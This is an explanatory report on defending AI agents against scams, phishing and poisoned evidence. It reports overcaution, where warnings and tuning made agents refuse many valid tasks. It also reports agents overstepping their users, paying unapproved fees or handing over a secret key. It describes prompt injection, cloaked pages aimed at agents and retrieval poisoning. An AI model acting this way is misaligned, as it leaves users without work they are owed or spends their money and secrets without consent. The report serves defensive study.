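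In Wu and colleagues' transcripts, agents that voiced a concern and continued most often cited the user's instructions as justification, and some treated a spending limit as approval for an unexpected fee. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which the site said would not count towards the rent, and then paid it. The user had asked for a rental but hadn't agreed to those terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

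### What a warning prevents and what it costs

Kanaan and colleagues also tried warning the model, in 44 words, that urgent deadlines, account checks and fees are common in fraud and that it should verify such claims through an official channel before acting.

With the warning, Gemini's harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but its valid actions fell from 89% to 48%. On 100 false and 100 genuine notices, the warning would prevent about 22 harms and lose 41 valid tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common false notices are and how much each mistake costs. If p is the share of notices that are false, H the cost of a harmful action and L the cost of a lost task, the warning pays only if

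0.22 × p × H > 0.41 × (1 − p) × L

If half the notices are false, the warning is worthwhile only if a harm is at least 1.9 times as bad as a lost task. If only 1% are false, the harm has to be about 185 times as bad. A stolen deposit might be, but a wrong calendar entry usually wouldn't. Gemini refused every request for login details or payments even without the warning, so the warning prevented only logistical harms.

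The downside was probably large because Gemini couldn't follow the warning. None of its four tools could look anything up, so it could avoid acting on an unverified claim only by refusing.

The trade-off was better for Gemma-2-27B, whose harmful actions fell by 20 points and valid ones by 7. Qwen's behaviour barely changed. In *ScamWorld*, a one-sentence warning reduced deception by 24 points on average across three models and completion of valid tasks by only 3. But Wu and colleagues designed every scam site to show a sign of the fraud that an agent could find if it checked before the final step, and real scam sites may not show one.

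### Training models to refuse

Fine-tuning reduced harmful actions more than the warning did. Kanaan and colleagues trained two models on 249 false notices, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine ones, each paired with the correct action. They then tested both models on the archived attacks and on genuine requests.

| Model and test | Harmful actions, before → after | Valid actions, before → after |
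|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5% → 27.3% | 97.5% → 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% → 70.9% | 97.5% → 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8% → 15.5% | 97.5% → 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% → 43.8% | 97.5% → 99.0% |

The protection was much weaker without the rating question. In that case, Llama's results varied so much across three training runs that the training may have had no effect. The models hadn't simply learned to refuse after a rating question, because the training examples didn't contain one. The test used the same four tools as the training, so an agent with unfamiliar tools might do worse.

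Training on genuine requests alone made both models more likely to take harmful actions. With the rating question included, Llama's rate of harmful actions rose from 77.5% to 97.2% after this training. Training an agent only to complete tasks well may therefore make it easier to deceive.

### Whether stronger models act on their doubts

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in models released between 2023 and early 2025. The models recognised more than 98% of risks described in general terms, but none acted safely in more than about a quarter of the tests. The gap between spotting a risk in a specific case and avoiding it was no smaller in more capable models.

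Some newer models do much better. In Zhou and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action, and GPT-6.1-sol took it in 3.6% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting. General-purpose models such as Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Max took it in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. But Claude Opus 5.5 completed only 78.4% of the harmless versions and GPT-6.1-sol only 83.6%, while the general-purpose models completed at least 91.8%. Nobody was lying to the agents in these tasks, so the results may not carry over to scams.

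### Limits enforced outside the model

A developer can also put limits in the software that carries out the agent's tool calls. When the agent proposes a payment, the software checks the amount and recipient against the company's rules. The software doesn't read the email behind the payment, so the email's wording can't affect the check. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) makes the same argument for keeping rules out of the model's input.

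A limit written in a prompt is much weaker than one enforced by software, because the model can ignore it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such rules "Pretty Please" requests. Zhou and colleagues tested limits on spending or entitlement, such as a maximum of £250 for a tour. Even when the user stated the limit, a DeepSeek model broke it in 61.0% of runs without step-by-step reasoning and 38.5% with it. Software that checked each booking against the limit for that task would have stopped these violations.

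Enforced limits also hold up against repeated attempts. An attacker who can keep trying will probably get past even an accurate agent, as calculated earlier, but the software will still block any action it forbids. Repeated attempts work as well as before for actions the software allows. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports this pattern, largely from simulations.

Take the earlier thief who emails an accounts department to say that a supplier has changed banks.

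| Limit | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approved recipients only | Payment to the thief's new account | A wrong payment to someone on the list |
| Spending cap | Losses above the cap | Smaller payments, repeated until someone notices |
| Confirmation before payment | Payments that the approver recognises as wrong | Payments that the approver believes are right |

Recipient rules have done well in tests with injected instructions. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. In the 240 banking tests where the agent tried to pay the attacker's account, the software blocked every such payment. But in 2.8% of the banking tests with one model and 7.9% with another, the agent sent the money to a different payee who was already in the payment history.

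A spending cap of £2,000 a day limits the company's loss to £6,000 if a fraud goes unnoticed for three days. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) proposes layered budgets for agents' computing costs, an arrangement that would also suit payments. A user can tighten a limit set by the company but can't loosen it.

Rules can also depend on where data came from. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into the report. A list of approved recipients would allow the email because the auditor is on the list, but software that tracks where the report's contents came from can block it. In their tests, such software cut unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one small model and from 58 to 7 with another.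 Each model completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. The models proposed just as many unsafe actions as before, so the protection didn't depend on their judgement.

These limits would do little about many of the logistics notices in *Beyond Belief*, because an agent can enter a false exam date in its user's calendar, or tell colleagues that the office is closed, without spending money or contacting anyone it isn't permitted to contact.

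### When a person approves the same false story

Asking for confirmation relies on a person to notice what the agent missed. In the supplier case, the agent asks an employee to approve a payment of £4,200 to the supplier's new account. The request accurately describes the payment, and the employee may have read the same email or the agent's summary of it. An employee who believes the email's claim will approve the payment and may also add the thief's account to the approved list.

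People often approve unsafe actions even when the evidence is available. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions with an ordinary approval prompt, 32.5% when the screen showed the user's original restriction and a full history, and 24.2% when it also summarised the consequences, though that last improvement could be chance. Approval of harmless actions fell from 91.7% with the simplest interface to 85.8% with the fullest. In the supplier case, however, a fuller history wouldn't expose the lie, because nothing in the agent's records contradicts the thief.

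The agent can also make the story more convincing by repeating it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated an approver who decides from the agent's own explanation. Showing an accurate description of the action beside that explanation gave no protection, but removing the explanation did.

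Frequent prompts weaken confirmation further. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising agents, uses a language model to decide which actions need approval. This can reduce prompts, but a deceived model may classify a harmful payment as routine. A fixed rule, such as requiring approval for every payment to a new account, doesn't have this weakness.

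Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and make checking easy. For a change of bank details, the payment software could show the supplier's phone number from the company's own records and hold the payment until an employee has called that number.

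## Checking senders, links and package names against outside records

An employee who calls a supplier on the number already on file is checking an email against a record that the sender can't change. Software can make similar checks almost instantly against records of domains, web addresses and packages. Each record covers one narrow fact, and an attacker can often make that fact look harmless.

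### What each record establishes

Suppose the thief in the supplier example registers a domain that resembles the supplier's, sends email from it and hosts a fake login page there. The table lists checks that software could run on that email, or on a package an agent is about to install.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email authentication | The domain in the sender's address authorised the message | Who owns the domain, and whether someone has broken into the account |
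| Registration date | How long ago someone registered the domain | Whether it has changed hands since |
| Certificate logs | When someone who controlled a host name got a certificate for it | What the site does |
| Blocklist | Someone has reported the address as malicious | Whether an unreported address is safe |
| Approved senders | The company already deals with this address | Whether a thief now controls it |
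| Package age and publisher | When the name first appeared, and which account published it | Whether the code is safe |
| Signed package provenance | Which source code and build process produced the file | Whether that source code is safe |

Email authentication combines three standards. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM has the sending server sign each message, and the owner publishes the key for verifying the signature. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain in the visible sender's address, and lets the owner ask other mail systems to reject messages that fail. These standards can stop messages that forge the supplier's real address. But the thief publishes the server list and key for his own look-alike domain, so his email passes.

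His login page also has a valid certificate, which lets a browser confirm that the server controls the name in the address. Certificate authorities issue certificates automatically, often for free, to anyone who can show control of the domain, and they record new ones in public logs. The supplier can watch these logs for names like its own and may find the look-alike before the first email goes out. But the logs contain host names, not individual pages, so they can't show when someone adds a malicious page to an existing site.

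Checking a domain's registration date makes things harder for a thief, unless he buys an old domain. The date stays the same when a domain is sold, and public registration records seldom reveal the sale because they usually hide the owner's name.

A list of approved senders works best against a look-alike domain, because the look-alike isn't on it. A password manager gives similar protection. It offers a saved password only on the domain where the user saved it, so it won't offer the password on another domain even if the login page is a perfect copy. Both checks compare the thief's domain with one that somebody recorded earlier. Neither helps if the thief has broken into the supplier's real email account or website.

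An agent could refuse to install packages less than a month old, which would give registries and security companies time to find malware. An attacker who has registered an invented name could wait out the month, but would risk discovery in the meantime. An age check also wouldn't have flagged tabula, the old package that a model may confuse with tabula-py.

Signed provenance records which source code and build steps produced a package, and it is signed through the service that built the package. It can reveal that someone swapped the file after the build. But an attacker can publish malicious source code, build it on the same service and receive a genuine signature. Provenance helps most when the agent knows which project the package should come from. The empty huggingface-cli package that Lanyado published could have carried valid signed provenance, but it would have pointed to his code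 instead of Hugging Face's.

### How many false alarms a new-domain warning would cause

Suppose 1% of 10,000 emails are phishing. Software that flags every email linking to a recently registered domain flags 60% of the phishing emails and 0.5% of the rest. These rates are invented for illustration.

Phishing emails flagged: 100 × 0.60 = 60

Legitimate emails flagged: 9,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50

The flag multiplies the odds that an email is phishing by 0.60/0.005, or 120, which makes it about twice as strong as the mismatched domains in PhishNChips. But only about 55% of the flagged emails are phishing, because legitimate emails outnumber phishing emails by 99 to 1. The roughly 9,890 emails that the software didn't flag include 40 phishing emails, so an unflagged email has a 0.4% chance of being phishing, down from 1%.

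If the company blocked every flagged email, it would lose 50 legitimate ones, mostly from new businesses, and the software would flag the same businesses again whenever they wrote. Phoning the sender before acting on a flagged request would take at most 110 calls. The company could make fewer calls by checking only emails that ask for money or a login, but many of the phishing emails in Litvak's test asked the reader only to view a document.

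Adding a check for recent certificates would remove few false alarms, because a new honest business also has a new certificate. The warning would also become less useful as attackers moved to older domains. If the warning caught only 10% of phishing, it would produce 10 hits and the same 50 false alarms.

### Detectors that gather evidence before deciding

*MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates suspicious web addresses. The researchers, from Purdue University and Amazon, report that it handles about 60,000 addresses a week in production.

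The agent has five tools and chooses which to use as it goes. Four examine the page's text, a screenshot of it, its individual images, and the links and redirects leading from it. The fifth searches the web, for example to check whether a domain is legitimate. The agent also keeps a record of earlier investigations. If it has seen enough similar pages, it skips the investigation and goes with the majority of its earlier verdicts on them.

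Chen and colleagues compared it mainly with methods that match brands to domains. These methods flag a page that looks like a bank's login page but isn't on one of the bank's domains. PhishIntention recognises the brand from the page's appearance and looks up its domains in a prepared list. PhishLLM relies on a language model's knowledge instead of a fixed list. MLLM uses one model to name the brand in a screenshot and another to judge whether the brand fits the address. They also compared it with URLTran, which classifies an address from its characters alone.

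The table shows results on TR-OP, a public collection of 5,000 phishing and 5,000 legitimate addresses, and on SocPhish, which the researchers collected from social media. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | TR-OP: recall | TR-OP: false positives | SocPhish: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 63% or 71% | 7% or 11% | 46.0% |
| PhishLLM | 72.0% | 6% | 72.0% |
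| MLLM | 85.0% | 19% | 80.3% |
| URLTran | 97.7% | under 2% | 80.4% |
| MemoPhishAgent | 98.6% | 12.5% | 91.4% |

(The paper gives two different results for PhishIntention on TR-OP.)

MemoPhishAgent had the highest recall on both collections, but it flagged twice as many legitimate sites on TR-OP as PhishLLM did. On DynaPD, another public collection, it caught 93.6% of phishing compared with PhishLLM's 77.4%, but its false positive rate was about 28% compared with PhishLLM's 6%. Chen and colleagues accept more false positives because a separate service verifies whatever the agent flags, but an agent deciding on its own whether to open a link doesn't have that second check.

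The phishing detector URLTran's results on TR-OP suggest that the collection is too easy. TR-OP takes its legitimate addresses from the 50,000 most popular domains and its phishing addresses from OpenPhish, so a detector can do well by learning how the two groups differ in style. Another collection, SocPhish, includes shortened links and pages on shared platforms such as sites.google.com, whose addresses look like legitimate ones. URLTran missed about a fifth of the phishing in SocPhish.

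The phishing addresses in TR-OP also date from 2023, so MemoPhishAgent's later web searches could have found reports that didn't exist when the pages were new. That would make the search tool look more useful than it would be on the day of an attack.

### Whether the gain comes from lookups or from the model

Chen and colleagues measured how much each part of their agent contributed by removing it. Recall fell from 91.4% to 76.0% without web search, to 72.8% without the page's text, and to 63.7% without the agent's memory of its own past cases. Web search added about 15 percentage points, less than the memory did.

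Even the 15 points are uncertain, because the researchers may have tested the full agent and the reduced versions on different addresses, which could explain part of the drop. The full agent's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with a test set in which about a fifth of the addresses are phishing, as in SocPhish, while the figures for the reduced versions are consistent with a set that is about half phishing.

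Four of the five tools examine material that the attacker wrote. The fifth, web search, is an external check, but a weak one because an attacker can plant search results, as Germain did with his hot dog contest. None of the five looks up a registration date or a list of approved senders.

More evidence didn't always lead to better decisions. A single prompt containing the page's text and a screenshot caught 71.1% of phishing, and 97% of the addresses it flagged were phishing. A second version that used all five tools in a fixed order caught 81.0%, but only 59% of the addresses it flagged were phishing. Chen and colleagues suggest it gave too much weight to weak evidence, as Litvak warned some models might.

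In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, Ji and Kim (2025) come closer to separating the two effects. They tested several detectors on 19,131 phishing sites and 243 legitimate ones. The language models received each site's address, code and screenshot but could not look anything up.

| Detector | Phishing detected |
|---|---|
| PhishIntention, original brand list | 27.9% |
| PhishIntention, longer list | 31.8% |
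| Phishpedia, original brand list | 35.2% |
| Phishpedia, longer list | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1, no lookups | 93.9% |

Phishpedia is another detector that matches logos to domains. The original lists included only 53 of the brands that the phishing sites imitated. Ji and Kim added another 190, which improved detection by four to eight points. GPT-4.1, which used no list, had a detection rate over 50 points higher. Most of the remaining failures can't have come from missing brands. The older detectors probably failed to recognise the brand on the page, so they had nothing to look up.

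This test suited GPT-4.1, which had learned many brands' real domains in training. The phishing sites imitated well-known brands, and the legitimate sites belonged to similarly well-known ones. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged only 2.9% of the legitimate sites but was unsure about another 22.2%, so an agent that opened only the sites GPT-4.1 judged legitimate would have rejected about a quarter of the legitimate sites. The test doesn't show how GPT-4.1 would treat small firms missing from its training data, for which outside records matter most.

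The two studies together suggest that more capable models are better at identifying who a page claims to be from. A lookup can then check whether that claim matches the address. PhishLLM is designed to combine these steps, but nearly two-thirds of the addresses it flagged in SocPhish were legitimate. One likely reason is that genuine promotional pages often show a brand's logo on someone else's domain.

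### Blocklists in ordinary and AI browsers

Ordinary browsers check the addresses people open against lists of reported pages, such as Google Safe Browsing's. An AI browser could do the same, and the check would not depend on its model's assessment of the page.

In *LayerX Finds that Perplexity’s Comet Browser is Up To 85% More Vulnerable*, Perlov and Warburg (2025) tested five browsers on the 100 most recent phishing pages from feeds such as OpenPhish and PhishTank. Microsoft Edge stopped 54%, Google Chrome 47% and Dia, an AI browser, 46%. Two other AI browsers, Comet and Genspark, each stopped 7%.

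LayerX, which ran the test, sells a browser add-on that it says detected phishing with 98% accuracy, so it had an interest in showing that browsers' own protection is weak. It reports no results for legitimate pages, so readers can't tell how many of those the add-on would block. The "85%" in the title is based on the number of phishing pages stopped. Comet stopped 7, which is 85% fewer than the 47 Chrome stopped. Comet let through 93 pages and Chrome 53, so Comet users would have reached 75% more of them.

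The gap between Comet and Chrome is much too large to be chance, but the gap between Edge and Chrome could be. Edge and Chrome gave different results on about 20 pages, and Edge was right on about 14 of them.

It is less clear why Comet did so badly. Dia and Chrome gave the same result on 97% of the pages, which suggests that both use Google's lists, and Perlov and Warburg infer that Comet and Genspark don't. But Moonlock's *AI browsers are clueless about phishing and scams, study finds* quotes Guardio as finding that Google's Safe Browsing was active in Comet, yet a page it should have blocked still opened. Comet may have had the list but failed to apply it to some pages.

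LayerX later ran the test on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which stopped six of 103 attacks. OpenAI shut Atlas down in August 2026, according to Dupple's *The Best AI Browser in 2026* (2026).

A newer and larger test, AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025), covers only ordinary browsers. The testing laboratory ran it in November 2025 on 250 phishing pages and 250 legitimate ones, with support from at least three vendors. Chrome blocked 41% of the phishing pages, Edge 65%, and Firefox and Opera 74% each. None of them blocked a legitimate page.

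These rates change quickly. Over the laboratory's four tests in 2025, Chrome fell from 70% to 41% while Opera rose from 45% to 74%. Chrome was back at 72% in January 2026, according to the Tech News 2025 blog post *Microsoft Edge* (2026). Each test used new phishing pages, so some of the change may come from the pages rather than the browsers. The laboratory ran another round in August 2026, but TechRadar's *NordVPN's antivirus tool blocks 94% of phishing sites in latest independent test* (2026) gives no browser results from it.

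Unlike a new-domain warning, a blocklist rarely blocks honest sites but misses pages that nobody has reported yet. If a list catches 41% of phishing pages and no legitimate ones, a page's absence from the list multiplies the odds that it is legitimate by only about 1.7 (1/0.59), so an agent shouldn't treat absence as approval.

Attackers also exploit the delay. Perlov and Warburg describe phishing kits that keep moving to new addresses, so the attacker has left an address by the time someone reports it. When they tried a page that wasn't on any list, all the browsers let it through.

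### OpenAI's check on links that an agent opens

OpenAI also compares links with a record, but does so to prevent leaks of private information. A request for a web page sends the full URL to the server, and the URL can contain private information. If an injected instruction causes an agent to put its user's email address into a URL's parameters and open the URL, the attacker can read the email address in the server's logs, even if the agent never shows it to anyone. The agent might open the URL in the background, for example while loading an image.

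OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a defence that checks links against an index of public web addresses. OpenAI builds the index with a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. An agent can open an address automatically only if software finds that exact address in the index. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

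An address already public on the web, independently of any conversation, is unlikely to contain a user's private data. This applies to a whole address but not to a domain, because an attacker can add private data to the end of a known address to create a new one. OpenAI considered allowing only trusted sites, but many of those redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on the attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which people would learn to click through without reading.

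OpenAI states that the check doesn't establish whether a page is trustworthy. A phishing page would pass if the crawler had found it, while a genuine link that a company made for one customer would fail because nobody else has seen it. OpenAI also asks for confirmation of every link to a site that has opted out of having its pages catalogued, even if the site is legitimate.

According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the same mechanism covers searches and page visits in Deep Research. When the mechanism detects that the agent would send out information from the conversation, it can show the user that information before asking for approval. This is more useful than a general warning because users can recognise their own data more easily than they can judge an unfamiliar site.

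Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement but points out that an agent can still leak small amounts of information through its choice of which public pages to open. The security researcher who wrote it had reported the original weakness to OpenAI almost three years earlier.

### How attackers get past accurate records

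An attacker doesn't need to falsify a record if its true contents look harmless. The simplest way to exploit this is to put a malicious page on a shared service such as flow.page, whose domain is old and has a valid certificate. Blocking the domain would also block everyone else's pages.

Matching brands to domains can also fail on shared hosting, where a platform's owner controls the domain but users make the pages. Chen and colleagues tested this on 500 addresses from SocPhish. On phishing pages hosted by large platforms, they added a line to the screenshot claiming that the page was the official site of the platform's owner, such as Google for a page on sites.google.com. MLLM's recall fell from 80% to 52%, because the brand it read from the page now matched the domain. MemoPhishAgent's recall fell only from 90% to 88%, probably because it had other evidence to consider.

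Chen and colleagues call the added line a prompt injection, but it is a false claim rather than an instruction. It works because the domain record appears to confirm it.

Software can sometimes treat users of a shared service separately. The Public Suffix List, which browser makers use, includes domains such as github.io, where each subdomain may belong to a different person. The list doesn't help with flow.page, where each user has a path instead of a subdomain.

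An attacker who breaks into a legitimate site gets its domain age, certificate and reputation, and perhaps its place on a company's approved list. Email from a hacked account also passes authentication, and the attacker can reply within a real conversation. A company can still verify a change of bank details by phoning the supplier, since the attacker controls the supplier's email but probably not its phone.

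An attacker can pass a check on a domain's age by buying an old one. A company can instead check its own records for how long it has exchanged email with the domain. The attacker can't acquire that history without buying or breaking into a business the company already deals with. But this check would flag every genuine new customer, so it suits payments better than ordinary email.

### Pages that change after the check

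Scanning a page checks only what the server sent at that moment. An attacker can put up a harmless page, wait for scanners to approve it and then replace it. The domain's registration date and certificate stay the same, and an address's presence in OpenAI's index doesn't guarantee that the page's content is unchanged.

Reusing old verdicts makes this problem worse. MemoPhishAgent can approve a page because similar pages were harmless in the past. Chen and colleagues assume that attackers can't alter the agent's memory, but they did test the effect of errors in it. Reversing half of the stored verdicts reduced recall from 91.4% to 74.9%.

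A server that uses cloaking sends different content to different visitors. Phishers have long used it to show security scanners a harmless page and their victims a malicious one. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, argues that attackers can now single out AI agents. The agents' browsers, network addresses and behaviour are often distinctive, and some companies publish details that identify their agents. The server could send the agent a malicious page while the user and a security scanner see nothing wrong at the same address.

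Zychlinski, who works at the security company JFrog, tested this on one internal website. The site showed people ordinary technical documentation, but showed an agent a page claiming that the agent first had to prove its identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. He used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports that the attack succeeded in all cases.

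He doesn't say how many attempts he made, and he doesn't report testing the site against commercial scanners or looking for such pages on the public web. His experiment shows that three models from 2025 would hand over a key when a documentation page contained a request for it, and that a server could recognise one coding tool, but not how often attackers do this or how reliably they could identify other agents.

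He suggests making agents look more like ordinary visitors and building scanners that imitate different kinds of visitor to expose cloaked sites. Either could work for a while, but attackers would look for new ways to tell visitors apart.

A more direct solution is for software to download a page once, inspect it and pass that same copy to the agent, so the server can't send the agent something different. This works for an article or a PDF but not for a site that sends new content each time the agent clicks or logs in.

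Packages are easier to check, because a package file doesn't have to change. A developer who has examined one can record its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. The installer then computes the hash of the file it downloads and rejects the file if its hash differs from the recorded one. The hashes will still match if the original contained something malicious that the developer missed.

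## Checking claims against independent documents

An agent can't check most claims in an email against records of domains and packages. If the thief writes that another firm has bought the supplier and will now collect payment on its invoices, looking up the sender's domain won't show whether the sale happened. The agent would have to find other documents that report the sale and decide which to believe.

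### The steps of a claim check and where an attacker can enter

Automated fact-checking usually involves identifying the claim, retrieving evidence and then generating a verdict (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025, *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*). The table splits the verdict into three parts because an attacker can interfere with each separately.

| Step | In the supplier example | How an attacker can interfere |
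|---|---|---|
| Isolate the claim | "Firm X has bought the supplier" | Present the claim as background to some other request |
| Search | Look for reports of the sale | Publish pages that match the likely search |
| Judge each source | Decide whether a report is credible | Imitate a news agency, or bury the genuine evidence |
| Combine the judgements | Weigh reports for and against | Repeat one story on many sites |
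| Answer or abstain | Accept the sale, reject it or ask someone | Create enough conflict to prevent an answer |

Aldahoul and Zaki (2025), in *Toward a Safer Web*, studied ways of disguising false claims. They had GPT-4o-mini turn false headlines into multiple-choice questions beginning with "why", foreign-language passages to translate and long articles to summarise. An explanation of why a mayor banned bicycles, for example, presupposes that the mayor banned them. Their detector compares each text with headlines that the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact have rated false, so it can't recognise a new false story that neither site has rated.

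Genuine evidence also helps less when a model has to find it in a long prompt. Bernardelle and colleagues asked five open models whether evidence supported or refuted a claim. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B was right 62% of the time without evidence and 82% with only the relevant evidence. When they put that evidence in the middle of about 16,000 tokens of unrelated text, accuracy fell to 52%, barely better than guessing. The position of the evidence affected Qwen3-32B much less. The unrelated text was harmless filler, but an attacker might achieve the same effect by getting long, irrelevant pages into the search results.

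### Self-checking and outside checking

Asking the model to check its own answer takes fewer resources. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) tested this on models that had received false facts, unwanted preferences, instructions or personas through their prompts and tools. Wang calls a response contaminated if it adopts the planted material.

Checking claims in the same conversation was unreliable. The planted text is still in the input during the check, so it can influence the check as well as the answer. Checking reduced the contamination rate from 100% to 55% in Gemini 2.0 Flash, made no difference in GPT-4o-mini and raised the rate from 70% to 80% in Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's increase is two responses out of 20, so it may be chance.

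In a separate experiment, Wang compared an outside check with a check in a fresh context, meaning a new call to the model without the planted text.

| Model | No check | Fresh context | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 70% | 15% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 50% | 40% | 0% |
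| MiniMax-Text-01 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 50% | 10% |

The fresh context reduced contamination by a median of 36.5%. The outside check left 10% or less in seven of the eight models. Each figure comes from about 20 responses, so differences between individual models are uncertain, but the outside check did better than the fresh context for all eight. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which Wang also used to judge whether responses were contaminated, improved the most from a fresh context.

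Wang describes the outside check as a comparison with reference outputs produced before the contamination, and calls its results an upper bound for that reason. Few real systems would have such references, and anyone who already has a correct answer has little need to ask the model. References are more realistic for repeated tasks, such as confirming that a tool still returns the same result as last week. Wang also describes the check as one model checking another, which wouldn't require reference answers but would depend on the second model being right where the first is wrong.

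Checking a claim in a fresh context removes the attacker's text but adds no evidence. The model can reject a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon, because it learned otherwise in training, but it can't verify whether a firm bought a supplier last month. Some systems therefore combine the model's knowledge with outside documents. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes one, AstuteRAG, that first asks the model what it already knows, then looks for where this agrees or conflicts with the retrieved passages.

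### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary retrieval, the model reads all the passages together, so one false passage can affect how it uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence, RobustRAG, that prevents this. The model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages. Software then combines the answers and limits how much each can contribute.

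The simplest way to combine the answers from separate passages is a vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages. Eight lead to answer A, one leads to answer B, and one contains nothing relevant, so the model abstains on that passage. An attacker who wants answer B gains most by replacing passages that supported A, because each replacement takes a vote from A and gives one to B.

| Passages replaced | Votes for A | Votes for B | Abstentions |
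|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

If A starts with a votes, B with b, and the attacker replaces r passages, A still wins as long as

a − r > b + r, or r < (a − b)/2

Here (8 − 1)/2 is 3.5, so A always wins after three replacements, but not always after four. The wording of the false passages doesn't matter because each passage gets at most one vote.

This is the worst case, because an attacker who can only add pages to the web can't choose which passages to displace. The added pages push the lowest-ranked passages out of the top ten, whichever answers they support. If the two lowest were the passage for B and the irrelevant one, four false passages would displace those two and two passages for A, leaving A ahead by 6 to 4.

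Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards those that appear in few answers. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token across the separate inputs. This version is better suited to long answers, for which keywords lose too much information.

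Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on GPT-3.5 and two small open models, mostly with one bad passage in ten. It reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG and prompt injection from over 90% to about 10%. Without an attack, it correctly answered 71% of RealtimeQA's questions about recent news, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote.

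All of this assumes that the attacker controls few of the retrieved passages, which is reasonable for a popular question with many good pages. But if all the retrieved passages are false, as they could be in the original PoisonedRAG tests, the attacker controls every vote. Voting also can't correct a mistake that most of the legitimate passages share, such as an outdated returns policy.

### Looking for contradictions between answers

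*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each document, but uses the answers to decide which documents to keep. A smaller language model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the main model answers from that set. If two sets are equally large, the software picks the one with higher-ranked documents. For example, if documents 1, 2 and 3 agree, and documents 1, 2 and 5 also agree, but 3 and 5 contradict each other, the software keeps 1, 2 and 3.

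Shen and colleagues report that their method resists attacks better than earlier ones and does well on long answers. They prove that if the contradiction checker never makes a mistake, the method keeps exactly the honest documents whenever these are a majority. With an imperfect checker, their theorem covers attackers who control up to a fifth of the documents, and the chance of keeping a false document shrinks quickly as the number of documents grows.

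The theorem's conditions are strict, however. The probability that the checker wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers must be below 1/(2m), where m is the number of honest documents. That limit is about 6% with eight honest documents and about 0.6% with 80. The proof needs many documents to give a strong guarantee, but more documents require a more accurate checker. The checker that Shen and colleagues use misclassifies about 9% of pairs in a standard test and 30% in a deliberately difficult one. Those figures include other kinds of error, so they don't show whether the checker meets the condition.

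The two methods also treat search rankings differently. Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can place a false passage at any rank. Shen and colleagues argue that rank is evidence of reliability because search engines have spent over two decades making the top positions hard to capture. Either assumption can be right, depending on the question, because reaching the top results is difficult for a well-covered topic but easier when there is no competition, as with Germain's hot dog page.

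### Poisoned evidence in a fact-checking system

Attackers can also corrupt a fact-checking system before anyone uses it. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, using two collections of real claims and web reports, one with three labels (true, half-true and false) and one with six, from "pants on fire" to true. They had Google's Gemma 3 write five false but fluent sentences about each training claim. For a true claim, these might describe a company denial, a contrary expert report and an audit that found no record of the event.

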